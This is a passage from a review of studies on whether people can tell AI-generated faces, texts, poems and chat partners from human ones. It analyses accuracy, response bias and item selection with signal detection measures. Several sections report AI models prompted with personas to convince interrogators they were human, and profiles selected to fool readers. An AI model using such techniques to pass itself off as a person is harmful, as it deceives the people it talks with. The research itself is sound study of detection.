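| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Reversed |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Reversed |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Reversed |
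| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | Uninformative |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | Uninformative |

The abstract lists first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics together as flawed signs of a human author, but their flaws differ. Contractions were more common in the AI profiles, so trusting them pushed readers towards the wrong answer. Family words and first-person pronouns were about equally common in both kinds of profile, so relying on them only added noise, as smooth skin did with the StyleGAN2 faces.

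Readers also used three good cues, which roughly offset the reversed ones. Readers who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time. A simple rule that classified a profile as AI-generated if at least one in three labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Ordinary people could therefore notice clues in the AI profiles, at least when asked about nonsense and repetition instead of about AI.

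Jakesch and colleagues then tried to exploit the habits by training classifiers to predict which profiles readers would take for human. The classifiers were right only about 58% of the time on new profiles, so the habits are a weak guide to any single judgment. But the researchers could generate as many profiles as they liked and keep only the top-scoring fifth. New readers called 65.7% of these selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the real profiles and 51.6% of the unselected AI ones.

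H was 34.3% and F was 48.3%, for a d′ of −0.36, if "not sure" counts as a suspicion of AI, as it does for Jakesch and colleagues. For the unselected profiles, d′ was zero. The same models had written both sets, so selecting for readers' expectations was enough to push performance from chance to below chance. A text could be selected without being well written. One profile for the freelancers' site described a grandmother in Iowa who liked doing different things but was "a master at none". However, the classifiers could use anything that predicted readers' suspicion, so this test does not show which features lowered readers' performance.

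### Spoken Finnish as a sign of a person

A much newer model produced a stronger reversal of the same kind. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people in Finland play a text game against ChatGPT 5.2. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and chose the one they thought was from the person. After at least three such rounds with the same pair, the judge gave a final verdict.

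Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail. Finnish is much rarer than English in training data, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Yet 17 of the final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is chance performance.

The judges' reasons show how this happened. The researchers sorted all 178 rounds by the main reason for the judge's choice, counting the least confident answers as undecided. When judges relied on memories, feelings or personal tastes, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 14% of rounds. When they relied on known weaknesses of language models, the margin was 29%. In the third of all rounds where they relied on language, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 35%.

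The linguistic reason judges gave most often was spoken Finnish. In 23 rounds a judge cited it as a sign of the human, and only 2 of these choices were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen describe a judge who asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing, was not to worry so much about what others think. The other, in more standard Finnish, was to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly picked the first as the human's, citing the missing comma and the slang.

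This belief probably has a sound origin. Sociologists have used the same game for two decades to test whether people can pass as members of a group they do not belong to, and language has been the most reliable way to catch them. Outsiders struggle to pick up local speech. The Finnish judges may have applied a test that works on human impostors to a machine that produces slang easily.

The experiment was small, with 23 rounds from 16 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The two researchers also agreed only moderately when they first sorted the reasons independently. Still, 15 wrong answers against 2 right ones is far from an even split. Judges who relied on other reasons did better, which brought the overall result up to chance.

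### What a persona does to the same model

The Finnish model wrote informally because it was instructed to, and a larger set of experiments in English shows how much such instructions matter. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Alan Turing's 1950 game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, and each conversation lasted up to five minutes.

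Every AI model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games the model also received a *persona*, with instructions to reply as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human in 73% of its games, so they were right 27% of the time. This is a forced-choice task, so d′ is √2 · z(27%), or about −0.87, a larger reversal than any in the face experiments.

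| AI system | Conversation | AI chosen as human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% | −0.32 |
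| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 56% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 1.35 |

Without the persona, interrogators usually identified GPT-4.5 correctly. Adding a few lines of persona instructions changed d′ from 0.51 to −0.87, with the same model and the same pool of interrogators. The term "false belief" is therefore a little unfair to the interrogators, because they were roughly right about how GPT-4.5 writes when it isn't told what sort of person to be.

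Jones and Bergen explain the result similarly. Interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. The interrogators' comments support this. They most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some who mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human said that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Verdicts based on a partner *not* knowing something that an AI should know were among the most accurate.

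The comparison was also uneven. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old, while the people in the test received no advice on how to seem human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people given the same instruction might have equalled GPT-4.5. They had also picked this persona and these models because both had done best in a preliminary study, so the −0.87 is not a result for a typical chatbot.

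#### Longer conversations and newer models

Jones and Bergen tested whether five minutes was too short by running a replication with 205 new Prolific participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, which was only marginally above chance after correction for multiple tests.

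The weaker reversal could come from the newer model or from the extra time. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa-3.1-405B, which played both versions against Prolific participants. Participants chose it as the human in 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. More time may help a little, but with about 150 games of each length, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

An earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a yes/no version in which the interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. This is higher than GPT-4.5's 73%, but most of it came from a general readiness to call partners human, since interrogators also judged real people to be human 71% of the time. H was therefore 23% and F was 29%, for a d′ of only −0.19.

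Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment suggests that models may be getting better at this. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona instructions. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who wrote quickly on a phone, used everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, and avoided lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. This persona closely matches what people expect a chatbot not to do. The researchers added only a limit that kept its answers about as long as the human's.

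People still do better than chance with some newer material. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants compared real group discussions on social media with simulated ones and picked the real one 61% of the time, a d′ of about 0.4. They were right more often when GPT-4o had written the simulation (66%) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%). The paper suggests that GPT-4o was easier to detect because it has the more polished style of a commercial assistant. Here, too, readers seem to do better when the model writes like an assistant.

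### Poems that readers liked too much

The main evidence for liking as an explanation comes from poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. They used five poems by each poet and the first five that ChatGPT produced when asked for a short poem in that poet's style. Each of 1,634 readers saw all ten poems for one named poet and said which were AI-generated.

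Readers correctly identified poems as human or AI-generated 46.6% of the time. Half the poems were AI-generated, so the rate at which readers called AI poems human (F) must have exceeded the rate at which they called human poems human (H) by 6.8 percentage points. If readers gave the two answers about equally often, their odds of calling a human poem human were about 0.76 times their odds of calling an AI poem human, and d′ was about −0.17. The reversal is real but modest, roughly a third the size of the one for White StyleGAN faces, and it rests on 16,340 judgments of only 100 poems.

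Porter and Machery also asked a separate group of 696 people to rate poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm, originality and wit. According to Nature Asia's press release, the researchers told a third of them that the poems were written by humans, another third that they were AI-generated, and the rest nothing. The people told nothing preferred the AI poems. People who believed a poem was AI-generated rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed it was human, whether or not the label was true.

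These results suggest how enjoyment could mislead readers. Their reaction to the labels shows that they expect to prefer human poetry, but they prefer ChatGPT's poems when they do not know who wrote them. A reader who assumes that a person probably wrote the poems they like will therefore pick the wrong author more often than not, which makes enjoyment a reversed cue in the terms of the lens model.

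Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Of the participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8% were not at all familiar with their assigned poet. When explaining their answers, participants wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than the AI ones.

That comment also points to a false belief that incoherence is a sign of a machine. The belief had been correct for profiles written by GPT-2 and GPT-3, where nonsense was one of the few cues that helped. The same habit misled readers when they compared simple verses by ChatGPT-3.5 with poems by T.S. Eliot, because the machine had become more coherent and the human texts were unusually difficult. Apparent incoherence was now a sign of a human writer.

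The experiment cannot separate the two mechanisms. A difficult poem is both harder to like and more likely to seem incoherent, so either mechanism would make readers attribute it to AI. Poems that are easy to understand but unpleasant to read would distinguish the two, because only readers who rely on liking should attribute them to AI. The people who rated the poems were also not the ones who judged their authorship, so the ratings show which poems readers liked in general, but not whether a reader's enjoyment of a poem led that reader to misjudge who wrote it.

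#### Davis's rule

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the word "indistinguishable". In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he proposed a rule that requires no literary taste. The rule classifies a poem as AI-generated if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies 87.8% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones, a d′ of about 2.3.

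The rule works because ChatGPT-3.5 wrote almost all its poems the same way. Davis examined 49 of the 50 and found that all but two used a simple alternating meter and all but six followed one of those two rhyme schemes. Even the imitations of Walt Whitman and Allen Ginsberg, who are famous for free verse, were mostly in rhyming four-line stanzas. The rule gets six human poems wrong, and five of them are sonnets by Shakespeare, the only poet whose form ChatGPT copied.

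Davis left out the fiftieth poem because ChatGPT had copied lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. A reader who attributed the poem to Chaucer was scored as wrong, even though Chaucer wrote those lines. This poem could account for at most about one of the 6.8 percentage points.

Davis's rule refutes the claim that the poems were indistinguishable in any general sense, but not the finding that these readers reversed the labels. If anything, it makes that finding more striking, since the readers had an excellent cue and still did worse than chance. Davis agrees that they had a mistaken idea of what AI poetry looks like, and probably of human poetry too. He expects that five labelled examples of each kind would correct it, but he did not test this.

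The rule also has limits, partly because Davis devised it after looking at the poems it sorts. He applied it to an anthology of 702 other poems and it was right 85% of the time, but people wrote all of these, so the check doesn't measure how well the rule would detect AI poems from another source. A newer model might not keep to four-line stanzas, especially if someone asked it not to. Both the reversal and the rule that exposes it may apply only to older models such as ChatGPT-3.5.

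Davis also accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why readers preferred the AI poems. He suspects that readers would have preferred more popular poets, such as Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, to the ones in the study. If readers liked their poems at least as much as ChatGPT's, their preferences would no longer push them towards the wrong answer.

### Teammates nobody suspected

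In most of these experiments, people knew they were looking for a machine, but the participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* did not. All 786 of them spent ten minutes in a three-person text chat, ranking survival equipment, discussing a moral dilemma about self-driving cars or inventing a film plot. The researchers asked them only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI.

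Participants labeled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. These published rates include "not sure" answers in the totals, although the paper describes leaving them out. Without them, the rates are 37.7% and 33.1%. The d′ is about 0.12 either way, just short of a statistically significant difference from zero, so detection was very poor but not worse than chance.

The paper also reports that individual values of d′ clustered around zero, but its conclusion that everyone was about equally bad is too strong. Each participant judged only two teammates, and in many groups both were human or both were AI, so individual estimates reveal little about a person's ability.

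The chats contained enough evidence for a statistical model using features of the messages to pick out the AI teammate in 95% of groups with two humans and one AI, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The AI agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and wrote in a more positive tone, but participants made no detectable use of either difference. A conversational style was one of the strongest signs of an AI, yet participants were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote that way.

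The researchers had created this reversed cue themselves by instructing the agents to write casually, with contractions, small imperfections and self-corrections. The personas in the Turing tests had a similar effect. Participants also tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but the researchers had programmed the agents to wait, so in groups with two humans and one AI, a quick reply did not help participants identify the AI.

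Neither cue had much influence. All the measured features of the messages together explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' answers, by a standard index of fit. This may be why d′ stayed near zero even though a conversational style was so misleading. People who are not looking for a machine during a chat may not gather evidence, reliable or misleading, for judging it afterwards.

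Participants' answers did follow their overall impression of each teammate. Teammates with similar ratings for humanness and trustworthiness tended to receive the same label. This resembles judging by liking, but here liking would have helped slightly, since participants trusted the human teammates a little more than the AI ones (5.47 compared with 5.22 on a seven-point scale). Liking misleads people when they like the AI better, and ChatGPT's advantage over Eliot did not carry over to these chats.

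The direction of causation is also unclear. Participants may have judged a teammate to be human because they trusted it, or trusted it because it seemed human. The poetry ratings show that beliefs about authorship can affect people's judgments, since labelling a poem as AI-generated lowered their opinion of it.

One part of the design comes closer to testing whether people treat liking a participant as evidence that it is human. The researchers made some agents supportive and others contrarian, and participants trusted the supportive ones considerably more (5.57 compared with 4.87). If liking does count as evidence, participants should have detected the supportive agents less often. In groups with two humans and one AI, d′ was −0.07 for supportive agents and 0.02 for contrarian ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but each estimate has a 95% confidence interval nearly 0.6 wide,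 so the data are compatible with either no effect of liking or a moderate one.

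## The case that judges simply lean towards answering "human"

Leaving aside "not sure" answers, participants in the group-chat study called about two thirds of their teammates human, whether the teammate was a person or an AI agent. *Response bias*, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence, could explain this and many other poor scores more simply than misread cues could. On this view, people answer "human" unless they have a strong reason not to.

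The habit is sensible. For most of their lives, nearly every face, letter and voice that today's adults came across belonged to a person. If AI items are rare, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should lean heavily towards "human", and signal detection theory says how heavily:

best c = ln(share of human items / share of AI items) / d′

A judge can miss about 19 out of 20 AI items while making the best possible use of the evidence. Suppose one item in ten is AI and the judge has a d′ of 1. The criterion that maximizes accuracy is then ln(9), or about 2.2. With it, the judge catches only 4.5% of the AI items, but wrongly suspects fewer than 1% of the human ones and is right slightly more than 90% of the time. A less sensitive judge should lean even further towards "human". At a d′ of 0.5 the best criterion is 4.4, which in practice means never answering "AI".

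In an experiment where half the items are AI, the best criterion is zero, but participants often don't know the proportion. A judge with a d′ of 1 who used the everyday criterion in such a test would be right only 52% of the time.

*Truth-default theory* describes a similar habit in conversation. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed it to explain why people are poor at catching lies. It holds that people assume what they hear is honest until something makes them suspicious. Ivory and colleagues apply the theory to AI detection, where the default is to accept a face or voice as real until there is enough evidence against it.

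The theory fits everyday encounters better than it fits experiments, because telling participants that some items are fake ought to make them suspicious. That suspicion can be strong. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which most participants confidently labelled many of the faces as fake, although all the photographs were authentic.

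### Three countries and three kinds of media

The largest body of evidence for a lean comes from *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022 and analysed the answers of 2,609. Each participant rated either portraits, voice recordings or short news articles on a scale from −3 (definitely non-human) to +3 (definitely human). Participants knew that they would see both human and AI-generated items, but not that exactly half were AI-generated.

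Average accuracy was below 50% for images in all three countries and below 60% for all other media. Participants in every country rated most items as human for every kind of media. The table converts the published percentages to the scoring used here, counting a rating of zero ("unsure") as "AI". d′ and c are calculated from the average rates.

| Items | Country | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
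| Images | US | 22% | 26% | 48.6% | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Images | Germany | 21% | 29% | 45.9% | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Images | China | 39% | 39% | 49.9% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Audio | US | 28% | 26% | 50.6% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Audio | Germany | 41% | 23% | 59.2% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Audio | China | 45% | 42% | 51.7% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Text | US | 30% | 27% | 51.5% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Text | Germany | 41% | 32% | 54.5% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
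| Text | China | 37% | 32% | 52.5% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

In all nine rows, the criterion is positive and participants missed more than half of the AI items. The actual lean may be stronger, because Frank and colleagues excluded anyone who gave every item the same rating, such as "definitely human".

Differences between groups also seem to reflect how readily people answer "human". American and Chinese participants were almost equally accurate with audio, but the Americans were much more likely to call a recording human, so they did better on real voices and worse on AI ones. Similarly, people who generally trust others did better on human items and worse on AI items with all three kinds of media. People with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, showed the opposite pattern. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that most people were guessing.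 In signal detection terms, trust and reflection mainly changed the threshold for answering "human".

#### Can the lean explain the image result?

A lean towards answering "human" can explain the result in China. Chinese participants labelled AI-generated faces and real photographs as AI equally often, and their accuracy was within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Frank and colleagues write that participants in all three countries did worse than chance on images, but the Chinese figure is indistinguishable from chance.

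A lean towards answering "human" cannot by itself explain the German result, because it would have left accuracy at 50%. If about a third of the German participants judged images, their average of 45.9% is about six standard errors below 50%. The American average is about two standard errors below. These estimates account for chance variation in which people took part but not in which faces were used, and there were only 16 faces of each kind.

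The lean explains most of the missed AI faces. German participants called 21% of the AI faces AI. With the same criterion but no ability to tell AI faces from human ones, they would have called 25% AI. The lean therefore accounts for 25 of the 29 percentage points between 21% and an even split, but for none of the shortfall in overall accuracy.

The reversal for White faces may explain what remains. Frank and colleagues took their images from Nightingale and Farid's collection, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. If participants reversed the labels only for White faces, as participants did in Miller's analysis of that collection, accuracy across all the faces should be about 48%. That is close to the American result, but the German result is lower.

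### Failures counted on AI items alone

Many striking figures about human detection give only the hit rate, which has no chance level of its own. University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces* (2026) reported that students had identified 33% of AI faces and described this as well below the chance level of 50%, but that level applies to accuracy over a balanced set.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of how well people detect AI-generated content. Three of the lowest results are hard to interpret because the false-alarm rate is missing.

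In Alkhofi (2025), 20 university instructors tried to spot machine translations from English into Arabic. Ramos's figure of 28% comes from converting an estimate of −0.948 in log-odds into a probability, which is described as the chance of correctly identifying a machine translation. If 28% is the share of machine translations that the instructors caught, as the wording suggests, they did worse than chance only if they also mistook more than 28% of the human translations for machine ones. Ramos nevertheless uses 28% as the low end of a range of accuracy rates. The high end, 67%, comes from a study of training plans.

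Another is Sarno, Solorio and colleagues' (2026) finding, cited by Ramos in *Framing digital inauthenticity*, that people's identification of AI faces "dipped below chance". The participants also judged phishing emails and text messages, and Sarno and colleagues report "poorer and riskier classifications" for the faces. In phishing research, a risky answer usually means accepting a suspicious item as genuine. With faces, participants therefore seem to have been both worse at telling real from fake and more inclined to answer "real", which could explain a low hit rate without a reversal. A reversal is still possible, because the study used GAN images, which produced one in Miller's and Gray's experiments.

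The remaining figure is a 29% hit rate for pictures from the image generator FLUX.1-dev, and here the false-alarm rate is known. The figure comes from *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025), in which 104 German-speaking adults judged 25 photographs and 25 AI images, five from each of five generators. The pictures showed landscapes, buildings and interiors. On average, participants correctly identified 14.78 of the photographs and called the rest AI, a false-alarm rate of 41%.

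A lean towards "human" can't explain the FLUX result, because these judges suspected the photographs considerably more often than the FLUX images. For FLUX.1-dev, the two rates give a balanced accuracy of 44% and a d′ of −0.32. Across all five generators, the same people caught 68% of the AI images and leaned slightly towards answering "AI", with a c of −0.12. (The abstract gives the share of AI images identified as 63.7%, but this is the overall accuracy on all 50 images.)

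The reversal for FLUX.1-dev still rests on only five images. Högemann and colleagues estimate that the 5,200 answers carry about as much information as 197 independent ones, because people's answers depended heavily on which picture they saw. Five other pictures from the same generator might have given a quite different hit rate.

Högemann and colleagues also found that people were less accurate on the FLUX images when they were more confident, and interpreted this as overconfidence. The finding may add little information beyond the hit rate. If people feel surer when they answer "human" than when they answer "AI", higher confidence will go with lower accuracy on any set made up only of AI items, because every "human" answer is wrong there.

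### The same lean with good and bad detection

If the lean caused below-chance accuracy, studies with a strong lean would tend to have a negative d′. Experiments that report both measures show no such connection.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked 785 people, mostly from the United States, India and Singapore, to rate how likely online posts were to be AI-generated. Participants leaned towards "human", especially with social media posts, but could still tell AI and human content apart, with an average d′ of 1.64. A judge with that d′ and no lean would be right 79% of the time, though Shen and colleagues describe the average as slightly better than guessing. The d′ was 0.87 for social media posts with only text and 2.83 for those with text and pictures, where a mismatch between the two often revealed that a post was AI-generated.

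Participants in the face study *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* received guidance from people or from an AI system. The study reports a d′ of 0.90 and a c of 0.28 (sign reversed to match the scoring here). A judge with those values would correctly identify about 57% of the AI faces and mistake about 23% of the real ones for AI.

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* found that its 37 children leaned towards answering "human" and that their mean sensitivity was slightly below zero (d′ = −0.08). They correctly judged 43% of faces, 47% of texts, 51% of artworks and 54% of objects. The study reports that accuracy was significantly below chance for faces and texts. However, the published averages and standard deviations imply test statistics only about half as large as those reported, and with these smaller values only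 the result for faces would be significant.

The portrait experiments fit the same pattern. d′ differed between Kramer's two sets of faces and between Gray's untrained groups, but the judges' lean hardly did. A lean towards "human" is common and explains why hit rates are so often low, but it does not determine whether d′ is positive or negative.

Ramos's review also suggests that accuracy below chance is much rarer than low hit rates. Of 34 estimates of accuracy, eight were significantly above 50% and only one was significantly below. The review uses the number of judges as the sample size, however many items each one judged, which makes the test less likely to find a significant difference in either direction.

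### When human items vary more than AI items

A lean towards answering "human" can push balanced accuracy below 50% in one case where AI items don't seem more human on average. The usual formula for d′ assumes that impressions of AI items and human items vary equally. If impressions of human items vary more, a judge who is cautious about answering "AI" will give that answer to a larger share of human items than of AI items.

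Suppose that the evidence for "AI" has an average of 0 for both kinds of item, with a standard deviation of 1 for human items and 0.5 for AI items. The judge answers "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5. For AI items this threshold is one standard deviation above the average, so H is 15.9%. For human items it is only half a standard deviation above, so F is 30.9%. Balanced accuracy is then:

½ + (15.9% − 30.9%)/2 = 42.5%

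The usual formula gives a d′ of −0.50, the same as for ChatGPT's fictional faces, although neither kind of item seems more AI-like on average.

Judges would then call odd human work artificial. Photographs of real people include strange lighting, awkward expressions and unusual features, and some human poems are very difficult. A generator that mostly produces typical faces or regular verse gives judges less reason for suspicion. If judges answer "AI" only for the strangest items, and most of those are human, they will give that answer more often for human work than for AI work.

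The result depends on where the judge puts the threshold:

| Threshold | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 43% | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 42.5% | −0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 69% | 57.5% | 0.5 |

With a threshold below zero, the judge calls most items AI and does better than chance, because the items that seem most human are also mostly human. A judge with truly reversed impressions and equal spreads would score below 50% at every threshold.

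#### Testing the explanation

If AI and human items seem equally AI-like on average, the AI item will seem more AI-like in exactly half of all pairs, so judges in a forced choice should score 50% even if one kind of item varies more than the other. Gray's ordinary participants scored 42% on this task, which a difference in variation alone cannot produce.

Taken alone, their yes/no results would have seemed to support it. After training, the participants' lean disappeared and their d′ rose almost to zero, much as in the third row of the table.

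Another test is to look at the items judges most often call AI and those they most often call human. If human items vary more, they should make up most of both groups. Four of the five faces that Miller's participants most often called AI were photographs, but four of the five they most often called human came from StyleGAN2. This is what we would expect if impressions were reversed, though ten faces is a small sample.

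The hit and false-alarm rates also show how unequal the spreads would have to be. If the averages are equal, the standard deviation for human items divided by that for AI items must be z(H)/z(F). For the German participants' judgments of images, this ratio is about 1.4, which seems plausible. It is about 2.4 for the FLUX.1-dev images and 2.8 for ChatGPT's fictional faces. For the White StyleGAN2 faces in Miller's reanalysis it is about 9, which is hard to believe. Participants called 48% of the photographs of real White faces AI, so their threshold must have been close to the average, and they should have called nearly half of the AI faces AI too, but they did so for only 30.5%.

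Unequal spread therefore cannot account for the clearest reversals with GAN faces, but it could explain the weaker ones, either alone or combined with a small difference in averages. Graded ratings would help to distinguish unequal spread from reversed impressions. An analyst can calculate H and F at every point on the scale and plot z(H) against z(F). Under the standard model, the plot is a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation for human items divided by the standard deviation for AI items. The worked example gives a line through the origin with a slope of 2. If the impressions are reversed and the spreads are equal, the slope is 1 and z(H) is negative where z(F) is zero.

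Frank and colleagues' seven-point ratings allow this test. The published standard deviations of the German ratings are nearly the same for photographs (1.84) and AI faces (1.81), so they give little support to unequal spread. But these figures also include differences in how participants used the scale, which could hide a difference between the items. The published summaries are also inconsistent, because the gap between American and German ratings of photographs is 0.68 points in one place and 0.15 in another. A proper test would have to fit the line to each participant's ratings separately.

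## The case that below-chance results come from the choice of items

Unequal spread is one way the items, rather than the judges, could push accuracy below 50%. A broader objection is that the result of any detection test depends on which AI items the researchers compare with which human items. On this view, true reversals are rare, and the reported below-chance results come from unbalanced selections of items.

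### How rare are below-chance results?

Ramos's review of studies from 2025 and 2026 seems to support the sceptics, because only one of its 34 accuracy estimates is reliably below 50% and eight are reliably above. The low estimate comes from *Content camouflage* (2026), in which Saucier and colleagues asked 565 people whether social media accounts belonged to humans or bots. It is doubtful evidence that people did worse than chance, since the study's other estimate was not below 50% and Ramos summarises the participants as performing "at essentially chance levels".

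But the count is a poor guide to how rare reversals are, because confidence intervals based only on the number of judges are usually too wide. Kramer's 110 participants were 41% accurate with ChatGPT's fictional faces, and Miller's 124 participants were 43% accurate. This method gives intervals of 32% to just over 50% for Kramer and 34% to 51% for Miller. Both include 50%, so neither experiment would count as below chance, although the mean d′ in each was at least five standard errors below zero.

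Ramos's review doesn't include the experiments by Miller, Kramer or Gray. Miller's is too old, but Kramer's and Gray's both date from 2025. Ramos searched one database and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. A study's average can also hide a below-chance result within it. Högemann's experiment is one of the eight with an average above 50%, even though the hit rate for FLUX.1-dev was 29%.

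Earlier results also cluster a little above 50%. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 62%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and all four confidence intervals included 50%.

Diel and colleagues also give a figure of 39%, which they describe as below chance. It comes from a pooled odds ratio of 0.64, converted as 0.64/(1 + 0.64). That conversion works for the odds of a single event but not for a ratio of two odds. If 0.64 is the odds of recognising a deepfake, then 39% is a hit rate, which cannot be compared with chance on its own. If 0.64 compares the odds of answering "fake" for deepfakes and for real items, it does indicate a reversal, but a judge with no bias toward either answer would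 then be 44% accurate. The pooled d′ did not differ significantly from zero, so the 39% is weak evidence of a general reversal.

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an average accuracy of 56.1% for faces alone across 51 experiments. This was significantly above chance, but results varied widely between experiments, as we would expect if the choice of faces matters.

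Accuracy also depends on subject matter. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues), more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in an online Microsoft quiz and were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Portraits are therefore not especially deceptive in general, even though the clearest below-chance results involve them.

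Overall accuracy is similar for video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI clips without sound, and participants classified 60% correctly. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still picture, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond the frame, and 43% of those generated from a text description. Participants still distinguished the text-generated clips from real ones slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.2, because they called only 36% of the real clips AI.

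Within this set, participants probably did suspect the text-to-video nature clips less often than real nature footage, though there were only two such text-to-video clips. Participants called about 52% of the real nature clips AI. They recognised 55% of the text-to-video clips of film scenes as AI, which leaves an average of about 37% for those of nature and history. The figure for nature alone would be below 52% unless participants recognised the historical clips far less often than 37% of the time.

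In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could call a text human, AI or a mixture. Excluding the "mixture" answers, they called 13 of 18 human texts AI, but only 3 of 13 texts that AI had written from scratch. These rates imply a d′ of −1.3, a larger reversal than GPT-4.5 produced in the Turing test. But raters answered "mixture" for 29 of the 60 texts. If they had instead classified all 29 correctly, they would have called 67% of the AI texts and 43% of the human texts AI, and there would have been no reversal.

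### Choosing the AI items

In an early test of selection, *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2021), Köbis and Mossink compared poems hand-picked from GPT-2's output with poems drawn from it at random. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), readers detected the random AI poems more accurately and liked the hand-picked ones more. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), on AI-generated classical Chinese poetry, also notes that readers struggled with the hand-picked poems. But the effect may have been modest, since *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes only small differences in detection between the two sets.

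Tucciarelli's face experiments measure the effect of item selection more clearly. Before the first study, four people rated the realism of 100 GAN faces, and four others rated 100 photographs. The researchers kept the 50 most realistic of each. With these selected faces, d′ was −0.13, where 0 is chance. In a later study, Tucciarelli and colleagues mixed selected and discarded faces of both kinds, and d′ was 0.05 for the selected faces and 0.30 for the discarded ones.

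The same people judged all four kinds of face in that study, so their average d′ and c also show how they would have scored with other pairings. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table are approximate.

| AI faces | Photographs | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Selected | 37% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Discarded | Discarded | 56% | 44% | 0.30 |
| Selected | Discarded | 37% | 44% | −0.19 |
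| Discarded | Selected | 56% | 35% | 0.54 |

If the researchers had kept the most realistic AI faces but compared them with the photographs they discarded, these participants would have scored below chance. With the opposite pairing, the same participants would have looked fairly competent, even though nothing about them had changed.

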